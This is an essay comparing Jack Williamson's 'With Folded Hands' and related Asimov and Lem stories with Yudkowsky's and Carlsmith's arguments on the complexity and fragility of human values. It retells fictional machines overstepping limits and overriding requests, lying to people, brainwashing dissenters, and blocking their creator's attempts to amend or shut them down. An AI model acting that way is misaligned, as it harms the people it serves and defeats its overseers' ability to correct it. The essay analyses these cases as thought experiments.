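# Stories of overprotective robots and the argument that human values are complex and fragile

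## What happens in "With Folded Hands"

"With Folded Hands" is a science fiction novelette by the American writer Jack Williamson (1908–2006), first published in July 1947. It is about the humanoids, small black robots whose only purpose is to serve people and keep them safe. They do this so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. The novelette is a protective-machine story, one in which machines ruin human life by sincerely serving human welfare.

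About sixty years after "With Folded Hands" was published, writers on artificial intelligence, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that human values are too complicated to fit into a short rule, and that a powerful machine with a nearly correct version of them would still bring disaster. Williamson's humanoids follow a short rule and bring disaster, but that doesn't clearly make the story an early statement of this argument. The answer depends largely on the details of the plot.

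### Publication

Astounding Science Fiction (1947), an American monthly edited by John W. Campbell, ran the story in its July issue below a line that revealed the plot: "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!" That line is already an interpretation, since it attributes the harm to protection alone. The story suited Campbell's taste. Moskowitz (1966), in *Doorway Into Time*, quotes a preface in which Campbell explained that a modern science fiction writer does more than predict atomic weapons, and cares chiefly about how those weapons will affect political, economic and cultural life. Williamson explored the same kinds of effects, but from a household appliance.

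Readers of the magazine were already familiar with well-meaning robots. Isaac Asimov had set out his Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a person, in a 1942 story. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, the Libertarian Futurist Society describes Williamson's novelette as a look at Asimov's robots from a different angle rather than a return to the hostile monsters of older fiction. Galaxy Press reports that Williamson later connected the story with a general unease about well-meant inventions and with his own overprotected childhood.

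Williamson followed the novelette with a serial, "...And Searching Mind", which ran in the same magazine from March to May 1948. It was published as a novel, *The Humanoids*, in 1949. The novel has a new hero, whom the humanoids finally brainwash into approving of them, and a different name for their inventor. *The Humanoids* (Williamson, 1996) includes both the novelette and the novel. The novelette has kept a high reputation among writers. Members of the Science Fiction Writers of America once voted on the best novelettes and novellas from before 1966, and *Science Fiction Hall of Fame, Volume Two* (Bova) lists it in the top ten from a ballot of seventy-six.

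### The free trial

Underhill sells big, clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers, on one of many planets that people have settled. When his own android starts to clear away a dinner nobody has eaten, he has to repeat "stop" slowly, in the right pitch and rhythm, before it halts. Business is poor, and he owes money to the bank and cannot pay for his next consignment. Walking home one afternoon, he comes across a building that was not there the week before. The sign in its window advertises the Humanoid Institute and its perfect mechanicals, with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." This motto is the Prime Directive, the rule behind everything the humanoids do.

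Inside, a humanoid greets Underhill by name instead of a salesman and offers him a free trial at home. It is smaller and slimmer than a man, with blind steel-colored eyes. It says that humanoids have already eliminated unhappiness on many other planets, and that it wants to discuss liquidating his business.

The next morning another humanoid is waiting in Underhill's office, and it knows him too. It explains that the separate units are only "the senses and limbs of our great brain on Wing IV", a planet 109 light-years away. Because they share one brain, Underhill cannot win over a sympathetic individual among them. The unit has brought a legal form assigning all his property to the Institute in exchange for its service. Underhill answers that he prefers to run his own business, support his own family and take care of himself. The humanoid tells him that this is impossible under the Prime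 Directive, since people no longer need to care for themselves.

Nobody forces Underhill to sign, but he comes under commercial and legal pressure, to which most of his neighbors gladly give in. One of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. A customer who bought an android the week before wants her money back because she has now seen something better. The bank, impressed by the Institute's deposits, refuses him another loan and calls in the old ones. Humanoids soon staff the bank and assist every judge and attorney. The bankruptcy goes through in a few days, and a humanoid bulldozes the agency. The court lets Underhill keep his house and his car, though he will soon stop driving.

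When he runs a stop light in a fury, a humanoid standing in for the police overtakes him. It has no interest in punishing him. It says that driving is too dangerous for humans, and that every car will have a humanoid driver once the service is complete. The town will need no police once every person is under complete supervision. It also tells him not to fear the humanoids' power, because they cannot injure anyone except to prevent a greater injury to somebody else.

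At home, Underhill's wife, Aurora, has accepted the free trial. The humanoid will not leave unless she asks it to, and she has no wish to ask. It has cleaned the house, done her hair, given their daughter a music lesson and cooked the most elaborate dinner Underhill can remember. It then starts rebuilding the house, and one morning he finds that it has lifted the roof while he slept and put a second story underneath. The new doors slide open by a hidden relay that only the humanoids can work. When he says he wants doorknobs, so that he can get into the bathroom without calling for help, the humanoid replies that human beings do not need to open doors. Its directive includes the verbs "serve" and "obey", but it is already putting its own idea of service ahead of a plain request.

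The humanoids also read happiness into their nine-word directive, which doesn't mention it. They talk about happiness constantly, and their maker also describes their purpose as the safety and happiness of men.

### The man who built them

That maker is living over Underhill's garage. Aurora has taken in a sick, ragged old man named Sledge, who claims to be a scientist and a refugee. Underhill assumes he is a fraud. He has a private game of counting the impossible statements her lodgers make, and Sledge makes many. Then the humanoid in the office uses one of Sledge's words, "rhodomagnetic", and Underhill realizes that the statements he had been counting were true.

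Rhodomagnetism is a force Williamson invented, tied to rhodium, ruthenium and palladium as ordinary magnetism is to iron, nickel and cobalt. In the story, Sledge discovered it sixty years earlier on Wing IV, where he taught atomic theory at a small college. A military grant funded his research, but the work looked like harmless mathematics, so the authorities cleared it for publication. Scientists abroad read the paper, and one of them seems to have accidentally set off a deposit of heavy ore. His country took the blast for an attack, and the war that followed killed most of the life on the planet in less than a year. Sledge survived underground, where he designed weapons.

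Sledge came out of the war guilty and without faith in human beings. He resolved to build machines that would always obey implanted commands, so that nobody could use them for war or crime. Politicians and soldiers wanted machines without such limits, and he fled from them to a poisoned, empty continent. There he built the Central, the single brain that controls every humanoid, and carefully protected it from human interference. He thought this protection was its best feature because he was worried about selfish men and fanatics, and he did not foresee that he might one day want to interfere himself.

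Sledge stayed there for years, perfecting the humanoids and planning how to introduce their service with the least opposition. Underhill remarks that he has encountered these methods. Sledge realized something was wrong when an assassin crossed burning lava fields to reach his office, screamed that he had come to set men free, and fired. The humanoids overpowered the man and operated on his brain. When Sledge saw him again, he was smiling, remembered nothing of his purpose, and kept whispering that he liked the humanoids. The humanoids then told Sledge that many people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy under the directive.

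Sledge went to look at the world he had made and found people sitting idle in splendid houses. The humanoids had declared most active sports too dangerous. They had forbidden science because laboratories can produce dangerous things, and had made scholarship pointless because they could answer any question. They rationed alcohol, supervised sex, and kept every means of suicide out of reach. People could still take up a hobby or walk in the park, under observation. Sledge thought this futility was worse than war or death.

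Sledge tried to change the directive so that people would be free to work, play, risk their lives, and take the consequences of their choices. He told Underhill that he had never meant the rule to be applied so thoroughly. The Central would not allow the change. Sledge had built in an order that no humanoid should touch him, enter the place where he was, or restrict his freedom unless he asked, but when he kept trying to reach the crucial relays, the humanoids set that order aside and shipped him off the planet. He has spent the nearly fifty years since then moving from world to world ahead of them. He has published his science on several planets in the hope of making people strong enough to resist, but the humanoids have always come too soon. Knowledge of rhodomagnetics is dangerous, so under the directive the people who have it need protection more than anyone.

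### The attempt on Wing IV

Sledge's one remaining plan is to destroy the planet Wing IV and the Central with it, which should stop every humanoid at once. On the kitchen table of the garage apartment, he is building a device that can send a beam to Wing IV and fuse the hydrogen in its seas. He still lacks a sighting instrument, and Underhill, who trained as an engineer, agrees to help make the parts.

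Underhill goes to fetch his tools and finds the workshop locked. The humanoids have already taken his son's darts, and they mean to remove the tools as well. When he bitterly suggests that they will offer the boy wooden blocks, a humanoid replies that wooden blocks are dangerously hard and splinters can be harmful, but that they do make plastic ones. Sledge's immunity gets the two men into the workshop, and they carry off a small lathe, a drill and a vise.

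While the work goes on, Moskowitz's text follows what happens to the family. Aurora loves the humanoids at first, but they stop her cooking her few favorite dishes because kitchens have hot stoves and sharp knives. They take the needles she uses for fine needlework, and then her novels, because the books are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Underhill finds her in tears after they stop her eating candy; a humanoid explains that the slightest excess weight reduces life expectancy. Their son Frank, who is ten, loses his football, skates and pocketknife, runs away, and gets as far as the road. Gay, who is eleven and has always meant to be a great musician, gives up the violin, although the humanoids have neither taken it away nor forbidden her to play. They have taught her well, and she has realized that however hard she practices, she will never play as well as they do.

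Gay's loss differs in kind from her mother's. More exceptions to the directive, allowing needles, knives, and candy in moderation, would have restored most of what Aurora missed, but it is hard to think of one that would have helped Gay.

When the device is ready, Sledge finds Wing IV on the screen, steadies his hands and sends the beam. Underhill watches the humanoids at work on a roof across the alley, but they go on working. Then one of them breaks the bolt on the door, comes in and switches the device off. The humanoids have known about the project all along. They learned from the assassin's equipment how to make a protective screen, and one now shields the Central. They let Sledge finish because they are running short of heavy metals for their power plants, and his fusion process will let them serve people forever, on every world of every star.

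Sledge collapses. The humanoid stands over him and does nothing, because the danger to the directive has passed and his immunity again bars it from hindering or helping him. The humanoids rush in only when he whispers that he gives up his immunity. They give him an injection and carry him gently away. One stays behind to ask Underhill why he took part. Underhill says that they are choking the life out of mankind. It replies that his attempt to break the Prime Directive proves that he, like other human beings, cannot tell good from evil, and that he must now accept their total service.

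The next day Underhill visits Sledge in the hospital. The old man looks healthier and sounds cheerful, and the back of his head is bandaged. A humanoid says that a benign brain tumor had for years made Sledge hallucinate, so that he believed he had created the humanoids and disliked the Prime Directive. Sledge is astonished, and says the humanoids are pretty wonderful, whoever designed them. Underhill knows that there was no tumor and that the machines have learned to lie to keep people content.

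On the drive home, the humanoid at the wheel notices Underhill trembling and asks what is wrong. Terrified of being given the same operation, he says he has just discovered that he is perfectly happy. His hands clench, relax, and fold on his knees, and the story ends with nothing left for him to do.

### The later claim about human values

From the late 2000s, Yudkowsky and others put forward an argument with two main parts. The first, complexity of value, is the claim that an adequate description of what humans value needs a large amount of information. A stronger version, incompressibility, holds that no short rule generates that description. The second part, fragility of value, is the claim that if a powerful optimizer's objective differs even slightly from what people value, it will lose most of that value. An optimizer is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on its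 objective, which is whatever its makers built or trained it to bring about. Complexity does not by itself imply fragility, since a photograph takes millions of bits to describe but is still recognizable when a few of them are wrong. A story could therefore illustrate one part of the argument and have no bearing on the other.

### Three senses of anticipation

To call "With Folded Hands" an anticipation of this argument might mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

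"With Folded Hands" may depict the same outcome that writers on AI warn about, in which powerful machines act on a goal that sounded good and leave a world that people would not want. The comparison is disputable because everyone in Two Rivers is alive and well housed at the end, while the writers on AI often have human extinction in mind.

A more demanding sense requires the story to give the same reason for the outcome as the later argument does. The humanoids would have to go wrong because their rule leaves out things that people value, because no rule that short could have included them all, and because strong pursuit of what the rule does contain destroys the rest. Many stories about ruinous machines would fail this test, including those in which the robots come to hate their masters. Williamson's story is harder to place, since Sledge offers four different explanations. He says that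 he tried to build a perfect machine and succeeded too well, that he had too much faith in facts and too little in men, that he never meant the directive to be applied so thoroughly, and that he guarded it too anxiously against tampering. Only the third comes close to the later argument, and it is a complaint about how far the machines took the rule, not a claim that every short rule would fail.

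Finally, it might mean that later writers took the idea from the story, directly or through other fiction. The dates and the resemblance can't prove this influence, since two people can reach the same thought sixty years apart without contact. Proving it requires a citation, a recollection, or a borrowed detail too odd to be a coincidence. Influence is also independent of the other two senses. A writer on AI could borrow the image of the smothering robot and supply new reasoning for it, and Williamson could have had the whole argument in 1947 without any of the later writers having read him.

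## The claim that no short rule captures what people value

We need to state the later writers' reason for expecting a short rule to fail precisely before we can tell whether Williamson shared it. Yudkowsky's version is a claim about information.

### How long a description would be

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cannot go back to people for advice or more data once it is built. He claims that its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data for it to act rightly, and that any simple goal proposed for it is almost certainly wrong.

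He measures complexity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record is likely to print it. Switching programming languages changes the measure by at most a fixed amount, because a program can begin with a translator from one language to the other.

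That fixed amount hardly matters for a million coin tosses, but it matters a lot for a short sentence. "Be good" takes seven characters in English, and a person can act on it only because they already know a great deal about goodness. If a machine starts without that knowledge, the instruction has to include the explanation. The number of words in a rule is therefore a poor guide to its complexity, even for the nine-word Prime Directive.

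Yudkowsky's main evidence that the description of what people value is long is a list by the American philosopher William Frankena of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, achievement, self-expression, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could encode this list in one page of Python code, though he admits that this is an intuition. Many of the items have no simple definition that separates their valuable forms from worthless ones. For example, counting the grains of sand on a beach produces knowledge, but few people would want a future full of such knowledge.

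Incompressibility is the claim that no short rule can generate everything people value, whereas one can generate every entry in a multiplication table. Yudkowsky explains the claim by contrasting values with factual reasoning. Evolution selected human ancestors for answering questions such as where to find fruit and which snakes were poisonous, yet their descendants were able to discover general relativity. He argues that this was possible because good reasoning about facts has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. He thinks that values have no such core, so a machine that handles three moral problems well may get a fourth one badly wrong.

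The claim covers only rules that state directly what to bring about. "Do what people would want you to do" is short, but a machine following it would have to get the missing information from people, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as a counterexample.

### Why evolution would leave many values

Frankena's list might still follow a pattern that nobody has spotted. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* gives a reason to doubt this, based on where human motives came from. Natural selection has a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on through its own offspring and those of its relatives. In principle, an animal could care only about this. It would eat because it knew it needed food to reproduce. It would refuse candy as soon as candy became bad for reproduction, and it would see no point in sex with birth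 control.

People are not like this, and Yudkowsky's explanation is that evolution began with brains that could not reason about fitness. An animal can't foresee that eating sugary food in the fall will help it have offspring the next summer, but evolution could produce a brain that enjoyed sugar. Over millions of years, similar rewards accumulated for eating, building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings and forming alliances. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to get more of what they already enjoyed. Evolution couldn't replace the old rewards with the single goal, as a programmer might have, because it can't rewrite a brain from scratch. The result was what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", which people pursue whether or not doing so leads to children.

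Aurora Underhill's candy is a small example of this. If she had wanted only what a sweet tooth was originally good for, she might have been grateful when the humanoid took the candy away.

The essay gives good reason to think that human motives don't reduce to reproduction, and fair reason to think that they don't reduce to one another, since the separate rewards dealt with separate problems. It is less helpful about how many motives there are. "A thousand" is a figure of speech, and a few dozen drives with simple triggers might take less space to describe than Yudkowsky supposes. People also don't endorse every motive they have. Evolution presumably gave them spite and envy too, which most people would leave out of a description of a good future. *Complexity of value*, an older entry on LessWrong, the community site that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, allows that one can coherently hold that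 only some human values matter morally and that those few are simple enough to handle.

### Counting the short descriptions

Yudkowsky has another argument for incompressibility, which does not rely on biology. Suppose that an exact description of what people value takes 1,000 bytes. He points out that hardly any strings of that length can be shortened, whatever the method.

A byte is eight bits, so there are 2^8000 different strings of 1,000 bytes. Each description produces only one string, so the strings with a description of 990 bytes or less cannot outnumber the descriptions of that length. There are 2^7921 − 1 of those, counting every sequence of up to 7,920 bits. Fewer than one string in 2^79, or about one in 600 billion trillion, can therefore be shortened by ten bytes or more. Yudkowsky gives the figure as fewer than 1 in 1024, which is true but very loose, because 1024 is 2^10, roughly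 the right figure for saving ten bits. A ten-byte description is closer to what people mean by a short rule, and fewer than one string in 2^7919 has one.

The calculation applies to strings picked at random, but most things people want to describe are not random. The first million digits of pi look patternless, yet a program of a few lines prints them. An ordinary compression program will shrink an English novel to less than half its size. Human values came from a physical process with plenty of structure, so they may be compressible as well.

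Yudkowsky concedes that a relatively simple program might pick out what humans value. It would re-run entire evolutionary histories, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it reached one that resembles humanity. If such a program exists, the Kolmogorov complexity of human value is low. He sets it aside because it would need an absurd amount of computing power, and because creating and discarding all those minds would be a terrible wrong. He therefore defends a narrower claim than the slogan about Kolmogorov complexity, namely that nobody has a practical and acceptable way to find a short statement of goals that would lead a machine to achieve enough of what is valuable.

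The narrower claim can be true when the broader one is false. For example, a random-number generator can turn a short secret number into a megabyte of output. The output then has a short description, but someone who doesn't know the secret number can't use it and has to copy out the whole megabyte. Human values could be like this, with evolution as the generator.

The counting sets the starting odds. If a proposed rule has only elegance in its favor, there is no reason to expect it to match something as particular as human values. Yudkowsky says he has no central proof that all such proposals fail. He expects them to, and he gives some examples, such as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce all human value to better compression of what the senses take in. A principle based on studying what people care about deserves better odds than a random string, and it has to be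 tested on cases. The calculation also applies only to exact copies. A short rule could miss details and still come close, and whether that is good enough depends on how fragile human values are rather than on length.

### Whether one good is enough

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, held that pleasure and the absence of pain are the only things good in themselves, and that people want freedom, knowledge and friends for the pleasure these bring. If he is right, a rule as short as "maximize happiness" captures everything people value.

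Yudkowsky replies by looking for other ways to get the same happiness. People with slightly more freedom may well be slightly happier, so a weak machine designed to increase happiness might give them some. A powerful machine could instead create an enormous number of brains and set each one to maximum happiness, without needing to give any of them freedom. Anyone who thinks this future is missing something must value more than happiness.

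A convinced hedonist can say that a universe of such brains would be the best possible one, and that other people's distaste for it is a prejudice. Yudkowsky's example can't refute them, because it relies on the judgments they propose to overrule. It does count against the claim that happiness is all people in fact value, which is the relevant claim here because the argument about AI starts from what people value. Whether human values should be reformed is a separate question, and the hedonist may be right about it.

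Even a convinced hedonist has to explain to the machine what happiness is. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that first suggests a universe full of tiny learning algorithms, all receiving high rewards. After some explanation and a few sets of labeled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more explanation, a person living in a simulation. When the programmer explains that relationships ought to be real, the AI asks what a good relationship is. It has to keep asking because each answer contains something it couldn't have inferred from the earlier ones.

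A hedonist would end this conversation earlier than most people, perhaps at the wire. They would still need to explain why the brain with the wire counts and the learning algorithm does not, and that requires a theory of which physical systems feel pleasure. If the correct theory turned out to be short, hedonism would be an exception to the claim that no short rule captures what people value. Nobody has such a theory now, so reducing the list of goods to pleasure alone doesn't yet produce a short rule.

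### The burning building

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of this claim, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), contains no AI. It puts the reader in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with their aged mother trapped inside. The reader owns an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome happens. The pump isn't conscious and doesn't take instructions in English, so the best the reader can do in a hurry is identify the mother with a photograph and set the pump to favor futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air, rapidly away from the center. The pump has a button for regretted wishes, but it steers away from futures in which anyone presses it, so a burning beam crushes the reader before they can.

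Suppose the next version of the wish forbids explosions, and the mother instead falls out of a second-story window and breaks her neck. The wisher could add that she must live, but also wants her unburned, not terrified, and still in touch with her family afterwards. Losing the family dog would be acceptable, though saving it would be better. Trading a stranger's life for hers would be wrong, but whether the same holds for a convicted murderer's life is a further question. Nobody lists all this when asking a neighbor for help, because the neighbor would never think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky concludes: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie is safe only if it already judges outcomes by all the wisher's standards, in which case no wish is needed.

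The example shows very well how much an ordinary request leaves to the listener, but it is weaker as proof that every short wish goes wrong. The pump adjusts the odds that each future already had. In Yudkowsky's illustration of a machine that spits out money, a $100 payout gets ten times the weight of a $10 payout. If a rescue by firefighters was already a thousand times likelier than an explosion, a weighting that gentle would normally bring firefighters. For the mother to die, the wish would have to reward extra distance steeply. A wish for her to be fifty meters away, with no bonus for going farther, might have worked that afternoon. But Yudkowsky needs to show only that no short wish would stay safe for every purpose and at every level of power, which is much more plausible.

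In May 2024 he added a note to the essay because people were citing it as a prediction that machines would fail to understand human values. He says the essay is about the complexity of what we have to get a machine to want, not about what the machine can know.

### Nine words

Frankena's list is useful for checking what people in the town of Two Rivers gain and lose under the humanoids. The humanoids supply life, health, peace and security, probably better than anyone ever has. They take away adventure, freedom, the pursuit of knowledge, the experience of achieving anything and most kinds of activity. Williamson showed a short rule leaving out a large part of what people value, and the missing parts are too varied for any single addition to cover.

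This illustrates that human values are complex, but it falls far short of showing that no short rule could capture them. The Prime Directive's failure shows only that it is a bad rule. Someone could answer that Sledge should have written a better one, and Sledge would agree. His attempt to amend it failed because he had protected the Central too well, not because he couldn't think of the words. Williamson never reveals whether the amended rule would have worked. The example of Gay's violin suggests that it would not have been enough, but it concerns only one girl and one amendment, and nobody in the story draws a general conclusion from it.

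The word "obey" makes the story an even worse test of Yudkowsky's claim. A machine that obeys gets new information from each order, so obedience is one of the indirect rules that the claim doesn't cover. A machine that only obeyed would have given Underhill his doorknobs, so the disaster has at least as much to do with which duty comes first as with the length of the rule.

### Asimov's robots and the meaning of harm

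Asimov's Three Laws explicitly rank his robots' duties. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with this duty, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. The humanoids behave as though they had the same ranking. A robot that took the clause about inaction as seriously as the humanoids take their directive would also have to stop people from driving. Asimov's robots mostly don't go that far because they have a narrower idea of harm, not because of how the laws are worded.

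He had already built a story on this word before he set out the three laws together. "Liar!", which appeared in Astounding in May 1941, is about Herbie, a robot that can read minds because of a manufacturing accident. Herbie has the usual rule against hurting people, but unlike other robots it can perceive disappointment and wounded pride, and it treats them as injuries. So it tells people what they want to hear. It assures Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that the colleague she secretly loves feels the same way. It tells an ambitious mathematician that the director has resigned and that he will take over. Neither is true. When the lies come out, Calvin confronts Herbie with a question that will hurt people whether or not it answers, and the robot breaks down.

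Herbie's rule is no longer than any other robot's, but Herbie knows more about people, so more things count as harm. A definition of harm would have to specify whether hurt feelings count, whether a comforting lie prevents harm or only postpones it, and how to weigh a small hurt now against a bigger one later. Asimov saw that one word can stand for a great deal of content. He didn't suggest that nobody could ever spell it out, and many of his robot stories are puzzles that the characters solve.

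In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to formalize some of what "harm" means in a paper named after Asimov's First Law. They were concerned with programs that run errands on a computer. A program told to free up disk space, for example, might delete files its owner needs. They also asked when a machine should prevent a person from harming herself, which the humanoids always do.

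Their proposal gives the programmer two kinds of constraint. One marks a condition that the program must never disturb, for instance that no file may disappear without a copy on tape. The other marks a condition that the program may disturb while it works, as long as it restores the condition afterwards. Neither defines harm, so someone has to list the conditions and extend the list for new kinds of files and tasks, even though the program acts only inside a computer. This modestly supports the claim that values are complex, but hardly supports the claim that they are incompressible, because researchers who wanted a safe program had no particular need to look for a deeper principle behind the list.

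### Trurl's recipes for happiness

To show that short rules fail in general, a story would need to include more than one. *In Hot Pursuit of Happiness*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1973), is something like this. It returns to Trurl and Klapaucius, the robot engineers of his comic *Cyberiad* stories, who can build practically anything. The English translation appeared in the anthology *View from Another Shore* two years after the Polish original.

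At the start of *In Hot Pursuit of Happiness*, Trurl is miserable because he and his friend Klapaucius have made peace between kingdoms and defeated tyrants but have never produced a state of Absolute Happiness. He wants to put this right. Klapaucius says that talk of programming happiness fills him with foreboding. He reminds Trurl of a hermit who tried to make the whole universe happy with a drug called Altruizine and came to a pitiful end. Klapaucius says that one can relieve people's cares and see that justice is done, but that no machinery can create happiness.

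Trurl goes ahead anyway, and he needs a unit of measurement. SFcrowsnest's *View From Another Shore*, a review of the anthology, quotes the definition of one hedon as the bliss of walking exactly four miles with a nail in one's boot and then getting rid of the nail. The definition is a joke, but it also shows how a short definition can go wrong, because someone could maximize hedons by making people walk with nails in their boots and then removing the nails, over and over.

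One of Trurl's first creations gives the story its Polish title, *Kobyszczę*, a contraction of a phrase that means roughly "blissful contemplator of existence". It is delighted by whatever it looks at. Trurl then breeds miniature societies and tries one recipe for happiness after another on them. They all go wrong, and he finally asks his dead teacher for advice, but the teacher scolds him.

This is closer to Yudkowsky than anything in Williamson. Like the tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, the contemplator meets the specification but is plainly not what anyone was hoping for. A reader of "With Folded Hands" can blame Sledge for careless work, but Trurl is one of the best engineers in the universe and can try as many times as he likes, so his repeated failures suggest that the recipes are at fault.

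A few failed rules are a small sample of the possible ones, and Trurl's all aim at happiness. Klapaucius objects that nobody can manufacture happiness, while Yudkowsky objects that happiness is only one of many things people value. If Klapaucius is right, even a complete description of what people value would not help Trurl.

In *The Future of AI*, Krzanowski and Polak (2021) retell another *Cyberiad* story, in which Trurl builds a machine that can make anything beginning with the letter n. When ordered to do Nothing, it starts removing things from the universe. Krzanowski and Polak take this as a warning that engineers can't foresee what an innocent-looking machine will do. The story resembles the burning building example, but the order to Trurl's machine was ambiguous and a clearer one would have avoided the damage, whereas the owner of the Outcome Pump loses their mother despite giving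 a perfectly precise order.

Rothfork (1977), in *Cybernetics and a Humanistic Fiction*, discusses another story, about a Machine to Grant Your Every Wish that is a fake with Trurl hiding inside. Rothfork thinks no genuine version could work, because wishes come from a physiology and a psychology that people barely understand, and engineering needs something more exact. This is close to the evolutionary argument, except that Yudkowsky attributes the difficulty to the number of things people wish for rather than to how obscure their wishes are.

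Lem had a different, general reason for distrusting recipes of this kind. Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, observes that the earthly paradise of Lem's early novels became sinister in his later work. In *Return from the Stars* (1961), a compulsory treatment removes both aggression and the ability to take risks from every child, so people give up exploring space and don't miss it. Jarzębski also quotes an interview in which Lem said that he longed for permanent truths, if only about basic human values, but was firmly convinced that there were none, because everything is historical. Williamson offers no reason as general as this. Lem's reason, however, counts against long rules as much as short ones. If he was right, even a thousand-page description of what people value would go out of date, whereas Yudkowsky assumes that there is something definite to describe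 and that the description is long.

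## The claim that a small error loses nearly everything

Even if no short rule captures what people value, the builders of a powerful machine could write a long one that gets most of it right. Fragility of value is the claim that a rule covering 95 percent of human values would produce a future close to worthless, rather than one about 95 percent as good as the best.

### A future without boredom

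Yudkowsky named the claim in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values reliably and in detail. His main example is boredom. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks a dislike of repetition. It works out the best experience it can and replays it forever. Every other human value helped to choose the experience, but Yudkowsky thinks the resulting future would be pointless.

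Yudkowsky gives two more examples. One mind knows which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another has every human value except a concern for subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. He admits he isn't sure this last case is possible. He claims only that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would be.

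However intelligent the machine was, it would not correct this mistake, because it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has, and those favor the replay. It would also not develop boredom as a useful habit. A machine looking for the best outcome should try new options for a while, as someone new to a town tries several restaurants, and then settle on the best one it has found once further searching is unlikely to be worth the effort. People go on wanting novelty beyond that point, which Yudkowsky attributes to the particular way they evolved.

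Yudkowsky has compared human values to a telephone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person 90 percent similar to their friend. In *Complexity of value*, he supposes that an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with only 950 of them might produce none of the value, because the missing 50 bytes specified that somebody has to be conscious to experience the happiness.

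Neither comparison is evidence that values behave this way. Telephone numbers are an extreme case, because numbers that look alike have nothing else in common. An error in a street address can do less harm, since a letter with the wrong house number still gets to the right street. The 950-byte figure is made up, and a different 50 bytes might have specified something nobody would miss.

One reader of *Value is Fragile* offered IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as a counterexample. Its method of scoring positions had about 8,000 parts, but an engineer who lost them all could build serviceable replacements knowing only that the aim was to win at chess. Another reader replied that this works because the parts were only a means to winning. If Deep Blue had enjoyed each part for its own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for it, however well the replacements played. On Yudkowsky's account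 of evolution, people are like this hypothetical Deep Blue, since they don't want what they enjoy replaced by whatever best serves reproduction. The reply explains why nobody could reconstruct lost values from a deeper goal, but it leaves open how much would be lost with each value.

### How hard the machine pushes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated the claim more carefully in two essays in 2024. He defines value as fragile if a future optimized very intensely for one set of values will by default be poor by the standards of a slightly different set. The intensity matters because similar values usually lead to the same ordinary choices. A weak machine picks from options much like the ones people already face, so a slight error in its values makes little difference to what it chooses.

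Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander to show how moral views can agree on everyday questions and diverge at the extremes. Utilitarians and religious moralists both approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But utilitarianism taken as far as possible might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have people spend all their time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compares the two views to subway lines that share several stops and then end on opposite sides of the map.

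Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that every small difference is disastrous. Someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also worries about the usual example in this debate, an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Its values are nothing like human ones, so even mild pursuit of them would leave little that people want. A better test would be an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of all three. It is much less clear how hard that AI would have to pursue those ideas before the results became terrible.

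The argument may also prove too much, because it applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with a universe that repeated one perfect experience, or with people living happily in simulations. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they got their way. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each find the other's ideal universe almost worthless. Someone could avoid this conclusion by supposing that all people would agree after enough thought, but Carlsmith calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. He thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better than paperclips. If he's right, some differences in values don't lose nearly everything, even under extreme optimization, and a defender of fragility has to say which ones do.

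### Adding and multiplying

How much a small error loses also depends on how different goods combine. Suppose that ten goods matter, and that a future gets a score from 0 to 1 on each. If the goods add, the value of the future is the average of the ten scores. If they multiply, it is the product. If two of the goods are critical, it is the average of the other eight scores multiplied by each of the two critical scores.

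| Scores | Goods add | Goods multiply | Two are critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary good at 0, the rest at 1 | 90% | 0% | 87.5% |
| One critical good at 0, the rest at 1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| All ten at 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 73% |
| All ten at 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 97% |

People who think that goods add together should not find value fragile. If goods multiply, a future can fail by missing one good completely or by falling a little short on all of them. For example, a future that scores 0.9 out of 1 on each of ten goods has a total value of only about 0.35.

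The last column fits Yudkowsky's position best, since he thinks only some omissions are fatal. In another essay he says he would put sympathy, boredom and consciousness first on a list of things the future can't do without. He adds that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three. That is hard to reconcile with the thousand exact bytes. If a few qualities are enough for a future worth having, the rest of the description can be rough, although each of those qualities may take many words to describe.

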